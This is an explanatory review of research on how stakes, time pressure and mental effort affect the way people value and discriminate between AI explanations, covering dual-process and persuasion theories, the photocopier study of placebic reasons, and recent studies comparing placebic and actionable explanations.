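# How stakes, time pressure and mental effort affect people's judgements of AI explanations

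## Concepts and theories of how people process explanations

An AI explanation is information shown to a person about why an artificial intelligence system produced a particular output, such as a loan refusal or a flagged medical scan. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops these explanations to try to make the systems easier to understand. How people respond to an explanation depends partly on the situation in which they read it, including how much is at stake, how much time they have and whether they know the subject. Psychologists and marketing researchers had theories about these influences well before AI explanations existed.

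*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional 67-year-old retiree called Jane, who asks her bank for a loan to renovate her home. The bank turns her down a few hours later, and its AI system gives her credit score and financial history as the basis for the decision. The refusal surprises Jane because she has always been careful with money. She wonders whether her age or retirement had something to do with it, and asks the chatbot on the bank's website.

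### What a researcher could measure

Jane's demand for explanation is how important she says having one is, or what she would sacrifice to get one, for example by waiting another day. Her appraisal is how she rates or ranks the explanation once she has seen it, for example as understandable, useful or trustworthy. A questionnaire can easily measure both, but neither measure shows whether she can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

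A researcher has to vary the explanation to find that out. Suppose some applicants in Jane's position read that their debt repayments take up 48% of their income and that the bank's limit is 40%. Others read that the bank declined their application because it did not meet the criteria for approval. The second explanation is worded like a reason but contains no information for the applicant. Discrimination is how much people's responses to the two explanations differ. If both groups rate their explanation five out of seven, appraisal is high and discrimination is zero.

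Overreliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. Suppose a loan officer has to confirm the system's refusal of Jane's application, and the system has counted a debt she paid off years ago. An officer who confirms the refusal has over-relied. The explanation could prevent this mistake if it lists the debt and the officer checks it, but it could also make the mistake more likely by looking thorough. A low rate of overreliance doesn't prove that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because an officer who overrules every refusal would avoid overreliance while also rejecting every correct refusal.

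These outcomes don't always go together in the same person. Jane may badly want an explanation but be content with an empty one. The officer may not want an explanation and may find it tedious, yet still catch the error because of it. So a finding about one outcome is weak evidence about the others.

Situations also vary in their stakes, professionalism and time pressure. The stakes are what someone could gain or lose from a decision, but people respond to perceived stakes, meaning how serious they think the consequences are. A refusal has higher stakes for Jane if she needs a stairlift to stay in her house than if she wants a nicer bathroom. Professionalism here means how much specialist knowledge is needed to understand a decision, not how anyone behaves. Credit scoring is more professional in this sense than film recommendation. Jane is under little time pressure because she can read the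 chatbot's answer over a whole evening, while the officer may have forty files to clear before lunch.

### Dual-process theory

Dual-process theory holds that people think in two ways, one fast and effortless, the other slow and effortful. It came out of research on logical reasoning. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) cites a 1975 paper by Wason and Evans among its origins, and *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016) traces it to Wason's experiments using a puzzle about choosing among four cards. By 2004 Stanovich could list 23 theories of this type. They come with tables of opposites (fast and slow, automatic and controlled, unconscious and conscious), and Evans (2008) found the descriptions of these attributes remarkably consistent across theories.

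Evans and Stanovich define Type 1 processes as those that run by themselves and need no working memory, the limited store in which people hold whatever they are thinking about. Type 2 processes do need working memory, and they let a person entertain a supposition while keeping it separate from what they take to be true. Speed and the other features in those tables usually go along with this distinction but don't define it. In their version of the theory, a Type 1 process supplies a default answer, which Type 2 thinking may or may not change. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary, objects that this looks much like a theory with a single process.

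Jane's default response is whatever comes to mind as she glances at the message, which could be "they must have checked" or, just as easily, "it's because I'm old". If she stops there, the content of the explanation has little effect on her judgement. Reading carefully would mean supposing something and following it through, such as asking whether the answer would change if her repayments were lower. An empty explanation gives her nothing to suppose, and by reading carefully she would have a chance of noticing that.

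Experiments suggest that a default of this sort can determine people's judgements. Evans and Stanovich reprint results from three 1983 experiments in which Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. People accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71% and 10%. One invalid argument used the premises that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap to conclude that some addictive things aren't cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Validity still mattered, since people accepted more valid than invalid arguments whether or not the conclusions were believable.

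Later experimenters made people do such tasks in a hurry or while holding something else in memory. In both cases, people reasoned less logically and were more influenced by whether a conclusion was believable. Evans and Stanovich emphasize this combination because, if hurry only made the task harder, people should guess more, which should weaken the influence of both belief and logic. If reading an explanation is at all like judging a syllogism, which is an assumption, people can accept an explanation just because it seems plausible, and are more likely to do so when time is short.

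The additional memory task in those experiments raised people's cognitive load, which is the demand on their working memory at a given moment. A long explanation full of unfamiliar terms can also raise it. Load differs from cognitive engagement, which is the mental effort a person puts in, and a fully engaged reader can still be overloaded. In the framework that Ahn and colleagues propose, the situation affects engagement first, and load arises later, when the person reads the explanation.

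A person who skims an explanation may still be doing a little Type 2 thinking, which Evans and Stanovich say can be quick and casual as well as slow and careful. They also warn that careful thinking doesn't guarantee the right answer, since Type 2 thinking can produce biases and Type 1 processes can produce correct answers. A lot depends on the environment. They call an environment benign when it contains useful, familiar cues that people have had plenty of practice with. It is hostile when such cues are missing, or when somebody else arranges them for their own advantage, as in supermarket design. A loan officer who has seen thousands of sound refusals might judge the next one well at a glance, but would judge badly that way if the system's mistakes came in equally polished wording.

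### The elaboration likelihood model

The elaboration likelihood model (ELM) comes from research on persuasion, which had produced conflicting results by the 1970s. For example, linking a message to an expert sometimes made it more persuasive, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made it less persuasive. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out the model in full in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, proposing that people change their minds by two routes. On the central route, people think carefully about information relevant to the merits of a case. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert source, without examining those merits. "Elaboration" is the careful thinking, and it comes in degrees, so the two routes are the ends of a continuum.

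Central processing requires both motivation and ability. People who can judge the arguments but don't care will rely on cues, and so will people who care a great deal but lack the knowledge or time. The second case matters for Jane because the decisions people care most about are often the ones they can't follow.

The ELM predicts that people who read an explanation carefully will respond mainly to the quality of its reasons, rating it higher if they are good and lower if they are poor. People who skim it should respond mainly to features such as the bank's name, the official layout or the length of the text. Petty and Cacioppo hold that opinions formed through careful thought (the central route) last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and predict behaviour better.

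The same information can work as an argument for one person and a cue for another. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with twenty statements in favour of the brand and a picture of two riders in the mountains. An older smoker worried about tar might weigh the statements, while a teenage non-smoker might notice only that there are many of them, which would make them a cue. The picture could also be a cue for one person and relevant information for another, such as a young smoker who cares about image. Similarly, Jane might treat a list of twelve credit factors as twelve reasons or just get a general impression of thoroughness, and her rating alone wouldn't show which.

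Careful thinking can still be biased. Petty and Cacioppo contrast a couple comparing mortgages, who have no stake in which bank turns out best, with parents deciding whether their children are delinquents. Jane is closer to the parents, since one possible conclusion is that she is a bad risk. Higher stakes might make her read the explanation more carefully and also look harder for faults in it. Elaboration is also narrower than mental effort, because it includes only thought about the subject at hand. A student who hasn't prepared for a multiple-choice test may think hard about whether "c" has come up too often without thinking about the subject of the test. Similarly, a loan officer could spend minutes on an explanation wondering what the manager would like to see, so reading time is an imperfect sign of elaboration.

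### The exam experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) ran the classic test of these ideas in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was reviewing its academic policies, and asked them to rate recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Each student heard one recording, which argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they could graduate.

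The researchers varied three things, each in two versions, which made eight conditions with about eighteen students in each:

- **Personal involvement.** The new policies would take effect the following year, and so apply to the listener, or in ten years' time.
- **Argument quality.** The strong version relied on statistics and data, for example that scores on achievement tests had stopped falling at universities with such exams. The weak one relied more on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author's who took an exam of this kind and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions contained eight arguments and were equally long.
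- **Source.** The report came from a class at a local high school or from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor.

The same man read all the recordings. Afterwards the students rated the idea of comprehensive exams on several scales, which the researchers combined into a standardised score. A score of zero is about average, and higher scores mean a more favourable attitude.

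| When the exam would start | Strong arguments, expert | Strong arguments, non-expert | Weak arguments, expert | Weak arguments, non-expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

In the top row, where the exam would affect them, students who heard strong arguments ended up in favour and students who heard weak ones ended up against, and it hardly mattered whose arguments they were. On average, strong arguments scored about 1.1 points higher than weak ones, and the expert source scored about 0.1 higher than the high-school class. In the bottom row, the gap between strong and weak arguments shrinks to about 0.3 and the gap between the sources grows to 0.7. Weak arguments from the Carnegie Commission did somewhat better than strong ones from the school class (0.25 against −0.12), but this difference wasn't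 statistically significant. A separate group of 18 students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

Involvement significantly changed the effects of both argument quality and source, but the evidence for the change in the source effect is weaker. The interaction with argument quality gave F(1, 137) = 6.05, while the interaction with source gave F = 3.92, which only just passes the conventional threshold for significance. Argument quality also affected how qualified the source seemed, more than the source's identity did. On an 11-point scale, students rated the Carnegie Commission as more qualified than the school class, by 6.8 to 5.7, but the same rating rose from 4.9 with weak arguments to 7.6 with strong ones.

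We can only infer from this pattern what the students thought while listening, but Petty and colleagues did ask them to write down the arguments they remembered. Students recalled more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones (4.2 against 3.2), but involvement made no difference to recall, and those who remembered more weren't more persuaded. Apparently the uninvolved students took in the message about as well as the involved ones but thought about it less. A memory test may therefore be a poor measure of engagement.

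In a similar experiment published a year earlier, Chaiken (1980) found that highly involved people were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, while less involved people were swayed by a likeable speaker. Petty and colleagues kept the number of arguments at eight because, they noted, the number can also be a cue. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a 1983 advertising study by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with a celebrity in place of the professor. However, studies of this kind of involvement have had "somewhat unstable results", according to the dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*.

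The exam experiment alone also can't justify applying its findings to the loan. The students judged a proposal after reading arguments meant to sell it, whereas Jane judges a decision that somebody has already made, or the explanation itself.

### Moderation: when stakes change the effect of quality

The exam experiment is an example of moderation. A moderator is a factor that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect, and in this case involvement changed the effect of argument quality. For explanations one can write the idea as

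V = b0 + b1Q + b2S + b3QS

where V is the value that a person gives to an explanation, Q is its quality (0 for poor, 1 for good) and S is the stakes (0 for low, 1 for high). Then b0 is the value of a poor explanation when little is at stake, and b1 is how much more a good one gets under the same low stakes. The coefficient b2 is what high stakes add to the value of a poor explanation. The last one, b3, is the interaction. The gap between a good and a poor explanation is b1 when stakes are low and b1 + b3 when they are high, so b3 is the change in discrimination.

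Here are two invented sets of ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. In both, b0 = 3 and b1 = 1. In case A, b2 = 1 and b3 = 0. In case B, b2 = −1 and b3 = 2.

| Invented ratings | Poor, low stakes | Good, low stakes | Poor, high stakes | Good, high stakes | Gap at low stakes | Gap at high stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Case B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

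In case A, high stakes make people value both explanations more, including the poor one, but don't make them better at telling the two apart. In case B, the average rating is 3.5 at both levels of stakes, but people are much better at telling the two apart when stakes are high.

Suppose a researcher shows people only good explanations. Ratings rise from 4 to 5 in both case A and case B, so the researcher can measure b2 + b3 but can't separate the two. A survey that asks how much people want an explanation is even less useful here, because nobody has seen an explanation yet and Q has no value.

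The exam results look like case B. If V is attitude to the exam, averaged over the two sources, the coefficients are about b0 = −0.20, b1 = 0.34, b2 = −0.29 and b3 = 0.77. When the exam was going to affect them, students thought worse of it after weak arguments and better of it after strong ones, as the ELM predicts for careful reading. A general rise in ratings, as in case A, would need another explanation. For example, people might be more grateful for any answer when a lot is at stake, or might assume that a bank takes more care over larger loans.

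### Motivation, opportunity, ability

The remaining theory, usually called the MOA model, comes from advertising research and is mostly about why people fail to process information. MacInnis, Moorman and Jaworski (1991), in *Enhancing and Measuring Consumers' Motivation, Opportunity, and Ability to Process Brand Information*, divide the causes into three. Motivation is the desire or readiness to process the information. Opportunity is the extent to which people are free of distraction and have enough time. Ability is the skill to interpret the information, which depends on relevant knowledge that the person can recall.

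In Jane's situation, stakes correspond fairly well to motivation, time pressure to opportunity, and professionalism to ability. The last match is loose because professionalism is a feature of the decision, while ability is a feature of the person. A retired mortgage broker making the same decision may easily understand a paragraph about credit utilisation that Jane cannot follow.

The MOA model predicts that people who read carefully connect the pieces of information, remember them better and form more stable opinions. According to MacInnis and colleagues, deeper processing affects how strong and lasting an attitude is, but whether it is positive depends on how compelling the content is and whether the audience was against it to start with. They expect people who skim to pay little attention to the content and to be influenced more by striking or emotionally appealing features. These predictions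 are close to those of the ELM, on which they draw.

The MOA model goes further by treating skimming as a symptom with several possible causes, each with its own remedy. If Jane doesn't care, it helps to show her how the matter concerns her. If the officer has no time, it helps to repeat the key point, use a picture that can be understood at a glance, or let the officer set the pace. If Jane can't follow the terms, she needs a concrete example. More time wouldn't solve a problem of ability unless she used it to find out what the terms mean.

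The causes also interact. MacInnis and colleagues cite studies in which humour drew attention to an advertisement but away from its message, increasing motivation but reducing opportunity. They note that experts may be *less* motivated to process information because they already feel sure of what they know. What gets people to read in detail can also depend on their knowledge. In *The Effects of Knowledge, Motivation, and Type of Message on Ad Processing*, experts were more likely to read in detail when given only a product's attributes, and novices when given its benefits.

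Serious medical and financial decisions tend to have high stakes and require professional knowledge, so people are more motivated to understand an explanation but have little ability to do so. Under both the ELM and the MOA model, they would try to read carefully, fail, and perhaps fall back on cues. People could therefore want explanations most when they are poor at telling good ones from bad.

People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait measured as need for cognition. Cacioppo and Petty introduced it in 1982 as "the tendency for an individual to engage in and enjoy thinking" (quoted in Improve with Metacognition's *The Need for Cognition Scale*). UBC Sauder's *Need for Cognition (NFC)* lists 34 items that people rate from 1 to 5, such as "I prefer complex to simple problems", and an 18-item version is widely used. The scale measures inclination, not intelligence.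 The encyclopedia article *Need for Cognition* notes that people who score low can match those who score high when a situation strongly calls for thought.

### Mediation: how stakes have their effect

If higher stakes make Jane more motivated, and her motivation changes how she rates the explanation, then motivation is a mediator: a factor through which one thing affects another. Moderation concerns when an effect is larger or smaller, and mediation concerns the path that it takes. In the simplest version there are two equations, with M for motivation:

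M = a0 + a1S

V = d0 + d1S + d2M

The effect of stakes through motivation is a1 × d2, and d1 is their effect by other means. In another invented example, high stakes raise motivation by 2 points, and each point of motivation adds 0.4 to the rating. The path through motivation then adds 0.8. If the rating rises by 1 point in total, the remaining 0.2 is d1. These numbers don't measure discernment, so Jane could value an empty explanation as much as a good one even if the case for mediation were complete and convincing.

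The ELM combines mediation and moderation, since stakes raise motivation and motivation strengthens the effect of explanation quality (Q). Replacing stakes (S) with motivation (M) in the moderation formula gives V = b0 + b1Q + b2M + b3QM. If high stakes raise motivation by a1, the gap in V between good and poor explanations widens by a1 × b3. For example, with invented values of a1 = 2 and b3 = 0.5, it widens by 1 point. Testing this requires an experiment that varies stakes and quality and measures motivation.

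Motivation is hard to measure. MacInnis and colleagues object that researchers often measure it by asking how important a decision is, although importance is a cause of motivation and may not produce it. Other researchers measure comprehension or the number of thoughts people report, but these also depend on opportunity and ability. MacInnis and colleagues prefer to ask people directly how much they wanted to process the information, though they acknowledge that this is only self-report.

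Even a good measure of motivation does not by itself show that motivation affects ratings. Experimenters can randomly assign participants to read about a high-stakes or a low-stakes loan, so a difference between the groups is due to the stakes. But they only measure motivation, and participants who report more of it may also know more about credit or tend to give high marks to everything on a questionnaire. Either would link motivation to ratings even if motivation had no effect on them. An interaction between stakes and explanation quality, with both randomly assigned, is therefore usually firmer evidence than a path through a factor that researchers only measured.

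## Explanations that say nothing: from the photocopier to AI advice

One way to test whether stakes make people better judges of explanations is to use a placebic explanation as the poor one. A placebic explanation is worded as a reason but gives no new information, much as a sugar pill looks like medicine but contains no drug. The term comes from a 1978 experiment that didn't involve computers, but researchers on AI explanations still cite it and borrow its design.

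### The photocopier experiment

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) suspected that much behaviour that looks thoughtful is habit. Their first experiment took place at a photocopier at the City University of New York. An experimenter sat at a nearby table until someone had put their papers on the machine and was about to pay, then walked over and asked to go first.

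The experimenters approached 120 people in this way, using three wordings. The plain request was "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" The other two versions added either an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

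"Because I have to make copies" adds no information, since there is little else to do at a copier. People who pay attention to what the experimenter says should therefore respond as if they had heard no reason, while people who habitually grant favours that come with a reason should respond as they would to a real one. Langer and colleagues predicted that people would act out of habit when the favour was small and pay attention when it was large, because a large favour gives them a motive to listen. The elaboration likelihood model (ELM) similarly predicts that argument quality matters more when people are motivated to think about the argument.

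| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The percentages follow the predicted pattern. For small favours, people agreed about as often when given the empty reason as when given the real one, and the two reasons together worked significantly better than the plain request (F(1, 114) = 6.35). For large favours, the empty reason worked no better than the plain request. The real reason worked better than both, but the difference was not significant (F(1, 114) = 2.83, p between .05 and .10). The size of the favour affected compliance far more than the wording did (F(1, 108) = 43.40).

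### Do people listen more when the favour is larger?

The experiment became famous in a simpler form. In an article based on his Nobel lecture, Daniel Kahneman wrote that people at the copier accepted almost any statement with the general form of an explanation. Language Log's *Generalization and truth* quotes this as an example of overgeneralising. The table supports that criticism, since 19 out of 25 people refused the large favour when given the empty reason.

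A more careful version is that people accept any reason when little is at stake but examine reasons when the stakes are higher. This is the interaction b3 in the moderation formula, with agreement to the request as V. Agreement was 1 percentage point higher with the real reason than with the empty one for small favours (94 − 93) and 18 points higher for large ones (42 − 24), so the real reason's advantage grew by 17 points.

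Chance could easily produce a difference of that size in groups this small. The squared standard error of a proportion p from n people is p(1 − p)/n, and for a comparison among four separate groups the squared errors add up:

SE = √(0.93 × 0.07/15 + 0.94 × 0.06/16 + 0.24 × 0.76/25 + 0.42 × 0.58/24) ≈ 0.16

The estimate is 17 points with a standard error of 16, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to +48 points. People may therefore scrutinise reasons much more when the favour is large, or they may scrutinise them slightly less. If the true figure were 17 points, a new experiment would need nearly seven times as many people in each group as the original to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

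The near-tie for small favours is also weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. One person refused after the empty reason and one after the real reason. Because 93% of people agreed after the empty reason, a real reason could have raised agreement by at most 7 percentage points, so the gap would have been small even if people had paid close attention.

The evidence is a little better that an empty reason helps with small favours but not with large ones. It raised agreement by 33 percentage points over the plain request for small favours and by nothing for large ones. The difference between these two effects has a standard error of about 19 points, so it is still less than two standard errors from zero. Across both sizes of favour, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one. The empty reason's overall advantage of 12.5 points over no reason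 has a standard error of about 11.

The groups were also so small that even the significant result may exaggerate the effect. Among people asked for a small favour, the difference between the empty reason and no reason has a standard error of about 14 points, so it would have to be roughly 28 points or more to count as significant. An experiment of this size would therefore either miss a modest effect or exaggerate it. The researchers planned their contrasts in advance, so they can't be accused of searching for a significant comparison, but this doesn't make the estimates more precise.

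The way the experiment varied the favour is also a weakness, because the favour's size depended partly on how many pages the other person had, which the experimenters didn't control. Somebody with two pages to copy was nearly certain to be asked for a large favour, and somebody with fifty for a small one. People who come to copy two pages may be in more of a hurry, or less willing to wait for other reasons. The stakes were also never more than a few minutes at a library copier, so even a solid result wouldn't show how people respond when the decision is about a loan or a diagnosis.

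### Attempts to repeat it

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tested different reasons for asking to use the copier. In her first study, of 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was within the experimenter's control ("because I don't want to wait") than when it was not ("because I feel really sick"). Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, compared controllable reasons with the 1978 requests. Fewer people again agreed when the reason was controllable, and neither study reproduced the 1978 results. In a fourth study, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think about the request, and concluded from their pattern of compliance that they had processed it in depth.

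These results count against the idea that any words after "because" will do. They are weaker evidence about empty explanations, because "I don't want to wait" is a bad reason but has clear content. People may notice that a stranger is being rude but miss that the stranger has told them nothing. The original team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That claim is modest, but its usefulness depends on knowing when each happens, and the 1978 data are too thin to settle that.

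Langer and colleagues also tested written messages, which are closer to what most AI systems produce. They sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only for its own return to Room 238, which didn't exist. Ten received it as a polite, unsigned request, the most common form among memos the researchers had collected from wastepaper baskets, and nine of them returned it. Of the 30 who received it in a less familiar form, 18 did. The difference (t(38) = 1.78, p < .05) is significant only in a one-tailed test, which ignores differences opposite to the predicted direction. Some secretaries might also have thought about the memo and returned it anyway, because that was less trouble than asking what it was for. The researchers also acknowledged that, in all their experiments, people who seemed not to be thinking may have been thinking about something else.

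### A salad for your mother

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) were, as far as they knew, the first to try placebic explanations with an AI system, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They built a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked 30 people to plan a diet with it for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones and ten saw real ones.

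One placebic explanation was that the app needed users' details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The real version described how the algorithm used the details to work out calorie and nutritional needs and build a plan from them. The real explanations also included the system's level of certainty for each recommendation.

Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten given placebic explanations and all ten given real ones. Eight people in each explanation group thought the scope and content of the explanations were just right. Six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm after real explanations and three did after placebic ones, but groups of ten are too small to tell whether that difference was due to chance, so Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests.

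Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. A split as uneven as none against four would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The placebic text here also included a promise of a better diet. Users read that they would reach the best result with the recommendation "since it was calculated by the algorithm", which doesn't explain the calculation. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they had put the best result ahead of their mother's tastes, so they may have been responding to the promise.

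The study's most useful idea may be its proposal that other researchers compare a new explanation with a placebic one as well as with none, just as drug trials use a placebo. If people trust a system more with an explanation than without one, the cause could be the explanation's content or its mere presence, and researchers need a placebic group to tell which.

### Chess moves and retirement ages

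*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a study from the University of Tulsa, adapted this design to test what people learn. Online workers practised chess puzzles with an assistant that recommended moves, then solved further puzzles alone. A placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous". An explanation that the researchers call actionable contains information people can reuse, such as that the move "forks the king and rook with your pawn".

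People who had practised with actionable explanations did better on the later puzzles than those who had practised with placebic ones (p = .024), but not significantly better than those who had practised without explanations. The three groups didn't differ significantly in satisfaction or in how much they thought the explanations had helped. The performance result should be treated with some caution because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes.

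Their second experiment, in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), is larger and cleaner. It gave 189 people, 63 per group, a task about US Social Security, the public pension. Americans who file for it later get higher monthly payments but collect them for fewer years. Participants saw invented individuals and couples, with their lifespans and the benefits they were due, and chose the age at which each person should file to get the most money overall.

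Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages after each answer. One group saw nothing more. A second group also read placebic explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." A third read actionable ones, for example that the person had a long lifespan, "so they should file later to increase their monthly payments". All three groups then answered ten new scenarios without explanations. The bonus for each choice shrank by a quarter of its maximum for every year of error.

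On the test, people who had read actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 2.87 years for those given no explanations and 3.05 for those given placebic ones. The p-values below are adjusted for comparing three pairs of groups, and values under .05 are significant.

| Comparison | Test error | Bonus | Satisfaction with practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actionable and placebic | .0025 | .0075 | .45 |
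| Actionable and none | .073 | .036 | .081 |
| Placebic and none | .47 | .85 | .61 |

Actionable explanations clearly beat placebic ones on both errors and bonuses. Their advantage over no explanation is less certain, because it was significant for bonuses but not for errors. Placebic explanations gave no detectable benefit. An equivalence test, used to check whether a difference is small enough to ignore, put the errors of the placebic and no-explanation groups within half a year of each other (p = .036).

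It is less clear how the actionable explanations helped. People who read them were already ahead of the placebic group by 0.41 years during practice, and the gap grew only to 0.53 years on the test. They may have learned the principle from the first few explanations. The groups may also have differed slightly from the start, which is unlikely with random assignment but possible.

### What the satisfaction ratings measured

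Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people found placebic and actionable explanations equally satisfying. This is well supported for one of the three ratings they collected, satisfaction with the AI agent. The two groups differed by only 0.04 of a standard deviation on this rating, and an equivalence test put the difference below half a point on the seven-point scale (p = .048).

The other two ratings favoured the actionable explanations, but not significantly. Readers rated them 0.30 standard deviations higher on explanatory power, meaning how much the explanations had helped them understand, and rated the practice section 0.23 higher. Neither difference passed the equivalence test. With 63 people per group, an experiment has a good chance (80%) of detecting only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so people may have been slightly aware that the actionable explanations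 were better.

Even so, the ratings were much less sensitive than the test. The two groups' errors differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, based on the spread implied by the published statistics. A designer with only the questionnaire would have had no good reason to prefer either agent, although people taught by one of them went on to make noticeably better decisions.

The design of the questionnaire accounts for some of this. Two of the three statements about the agent concerned how enjoyable it was, and only one mentioned its explanations. Each person also saw just one kind of explanation. Someone who reads ten placebic explanations has no actionable one to compare them with, and may reasonably rate an agent highly if it is polite and always right. People who saw both kinds side by side might tell them apart easily. Shymanski and colleagues suggest such a comparison in their chess paper,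 though they warn that the order of the explanations could affect the result.

Ratings also reflected how well people had done. Participants could see their errors on the test before they filled in the questionnaire, and those with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (r = −0.39) and gave the explanations more credit (r = −0.32). A good explanation could raise ratings by helping people to succeed, but people who did well for other reasons would also have thought better of whatever they had read. Satisfaction with the agent was unrelated to errors.

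Appraisal is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of discrimination or learning. Two explanations with the same rating can differ a lot in what they teach, and a high rating doesn't show that the explanation had any content. Neither Tulsa experiment found placebic explanations significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so we can't conclude that people always like an explanation better than none. In the chess study, the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which the researchers think may have irritated people.

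### Empty explanations and following advice

Other experiments tested whether people follow the AI's advice, and their results conflict. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022), people gave an answer, saw a recommendation and then answered again. They moved further towards the recommendation when it came with an explanation listing the factors that had mattered most. They moved just as far when the explanation didn't match the recommendation. They did respond to the quality of the AI's predictions, so they were paying some attention.

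In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the reverse. They asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest and showed them an AI's predictions. Some people also saw bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. Most people have opinions about pop songs, and participants tended to stick with their own intuitions. A bad explanation may put people off advice more when they already have a view.

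The reader's personality may matter as well. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed about 225 people blurred photographs with labels from a simulated AI. A placebic explanation read "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy", while a meaningful one mentioned a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. People who were uncomfortable with technology agreed more with labels that had no explanation than with labels that had one. Each extra point of comfort raised agreement by 0.27 more with meaningful explanations than with none, and by 0.21 more with placebic explanations than with none. The difference between these two figures is well within the margin of error. Comfort with technology therefore changed how people responded to having an explanation, but there is little sign that it changed how well they told a placebic explanation from a meaningful one.

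*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanatory text raised confidence regardless of its content. Its readers were language models standing in for people, so this can't count as evidence about human readers.

### Stakes and emptiness together

It is still an open question whether people respond differently to empty AI explanations when the stakes are higher. Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk app to match the small favour in the 1978 photocopier study, and wanted the experiment repeated with high-risk decisions such as medical ones. No published study seems to have done this by varying both the stakes and whether the explanation is empty.

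*In AI We Trust?* (Liu, 2021) comes closest to testing whether stakes change how people respond to placebic explanations. In the study, 491 people used a website presented as making decisions with AI. Liu varied whether they saw no explanation, a placebic one or a real one, and whether the system detected fake news or assessed personality. Those two tasks differ in many ways besides their stakes, so a difference in results between them couldn't be attributed to stakes alone. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) varied the stakes within a medical-style diagnosis task, using larger bonuses and a more dangerous disease, but the AI gave its advice without any explanation.

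The missing experiment would need four groups, combining high or low stakes with an empty or informative explanation. It would also need a measure that leaves room for the informative explanation to do better. The copier study's measure, agreement to small favours, did not leave that room. Researchers would need about 125 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that high stakes widen the gap between the two explanations by half a standard deviation.

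## How stakes change the importance people attach to explanations

There is much more evidence on the simpler question of whether people want an explanation more when the stakes are higher. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. They told participants that an AI system is explainable if someone can explain its decisions in non-technical terms. They then described various systems but didn't show any explanations, so the answers measure how much people want explanations, not how they judge the ones they get.

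### Ratings of real uses of AI

In the first study, 170 American online workers each rated 20 uses of AI, taken from news articles, technical reports and scientific papers. They scored how important it was that the AI was explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Half the participants read that the AI made the decision and half that it only advised a person, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

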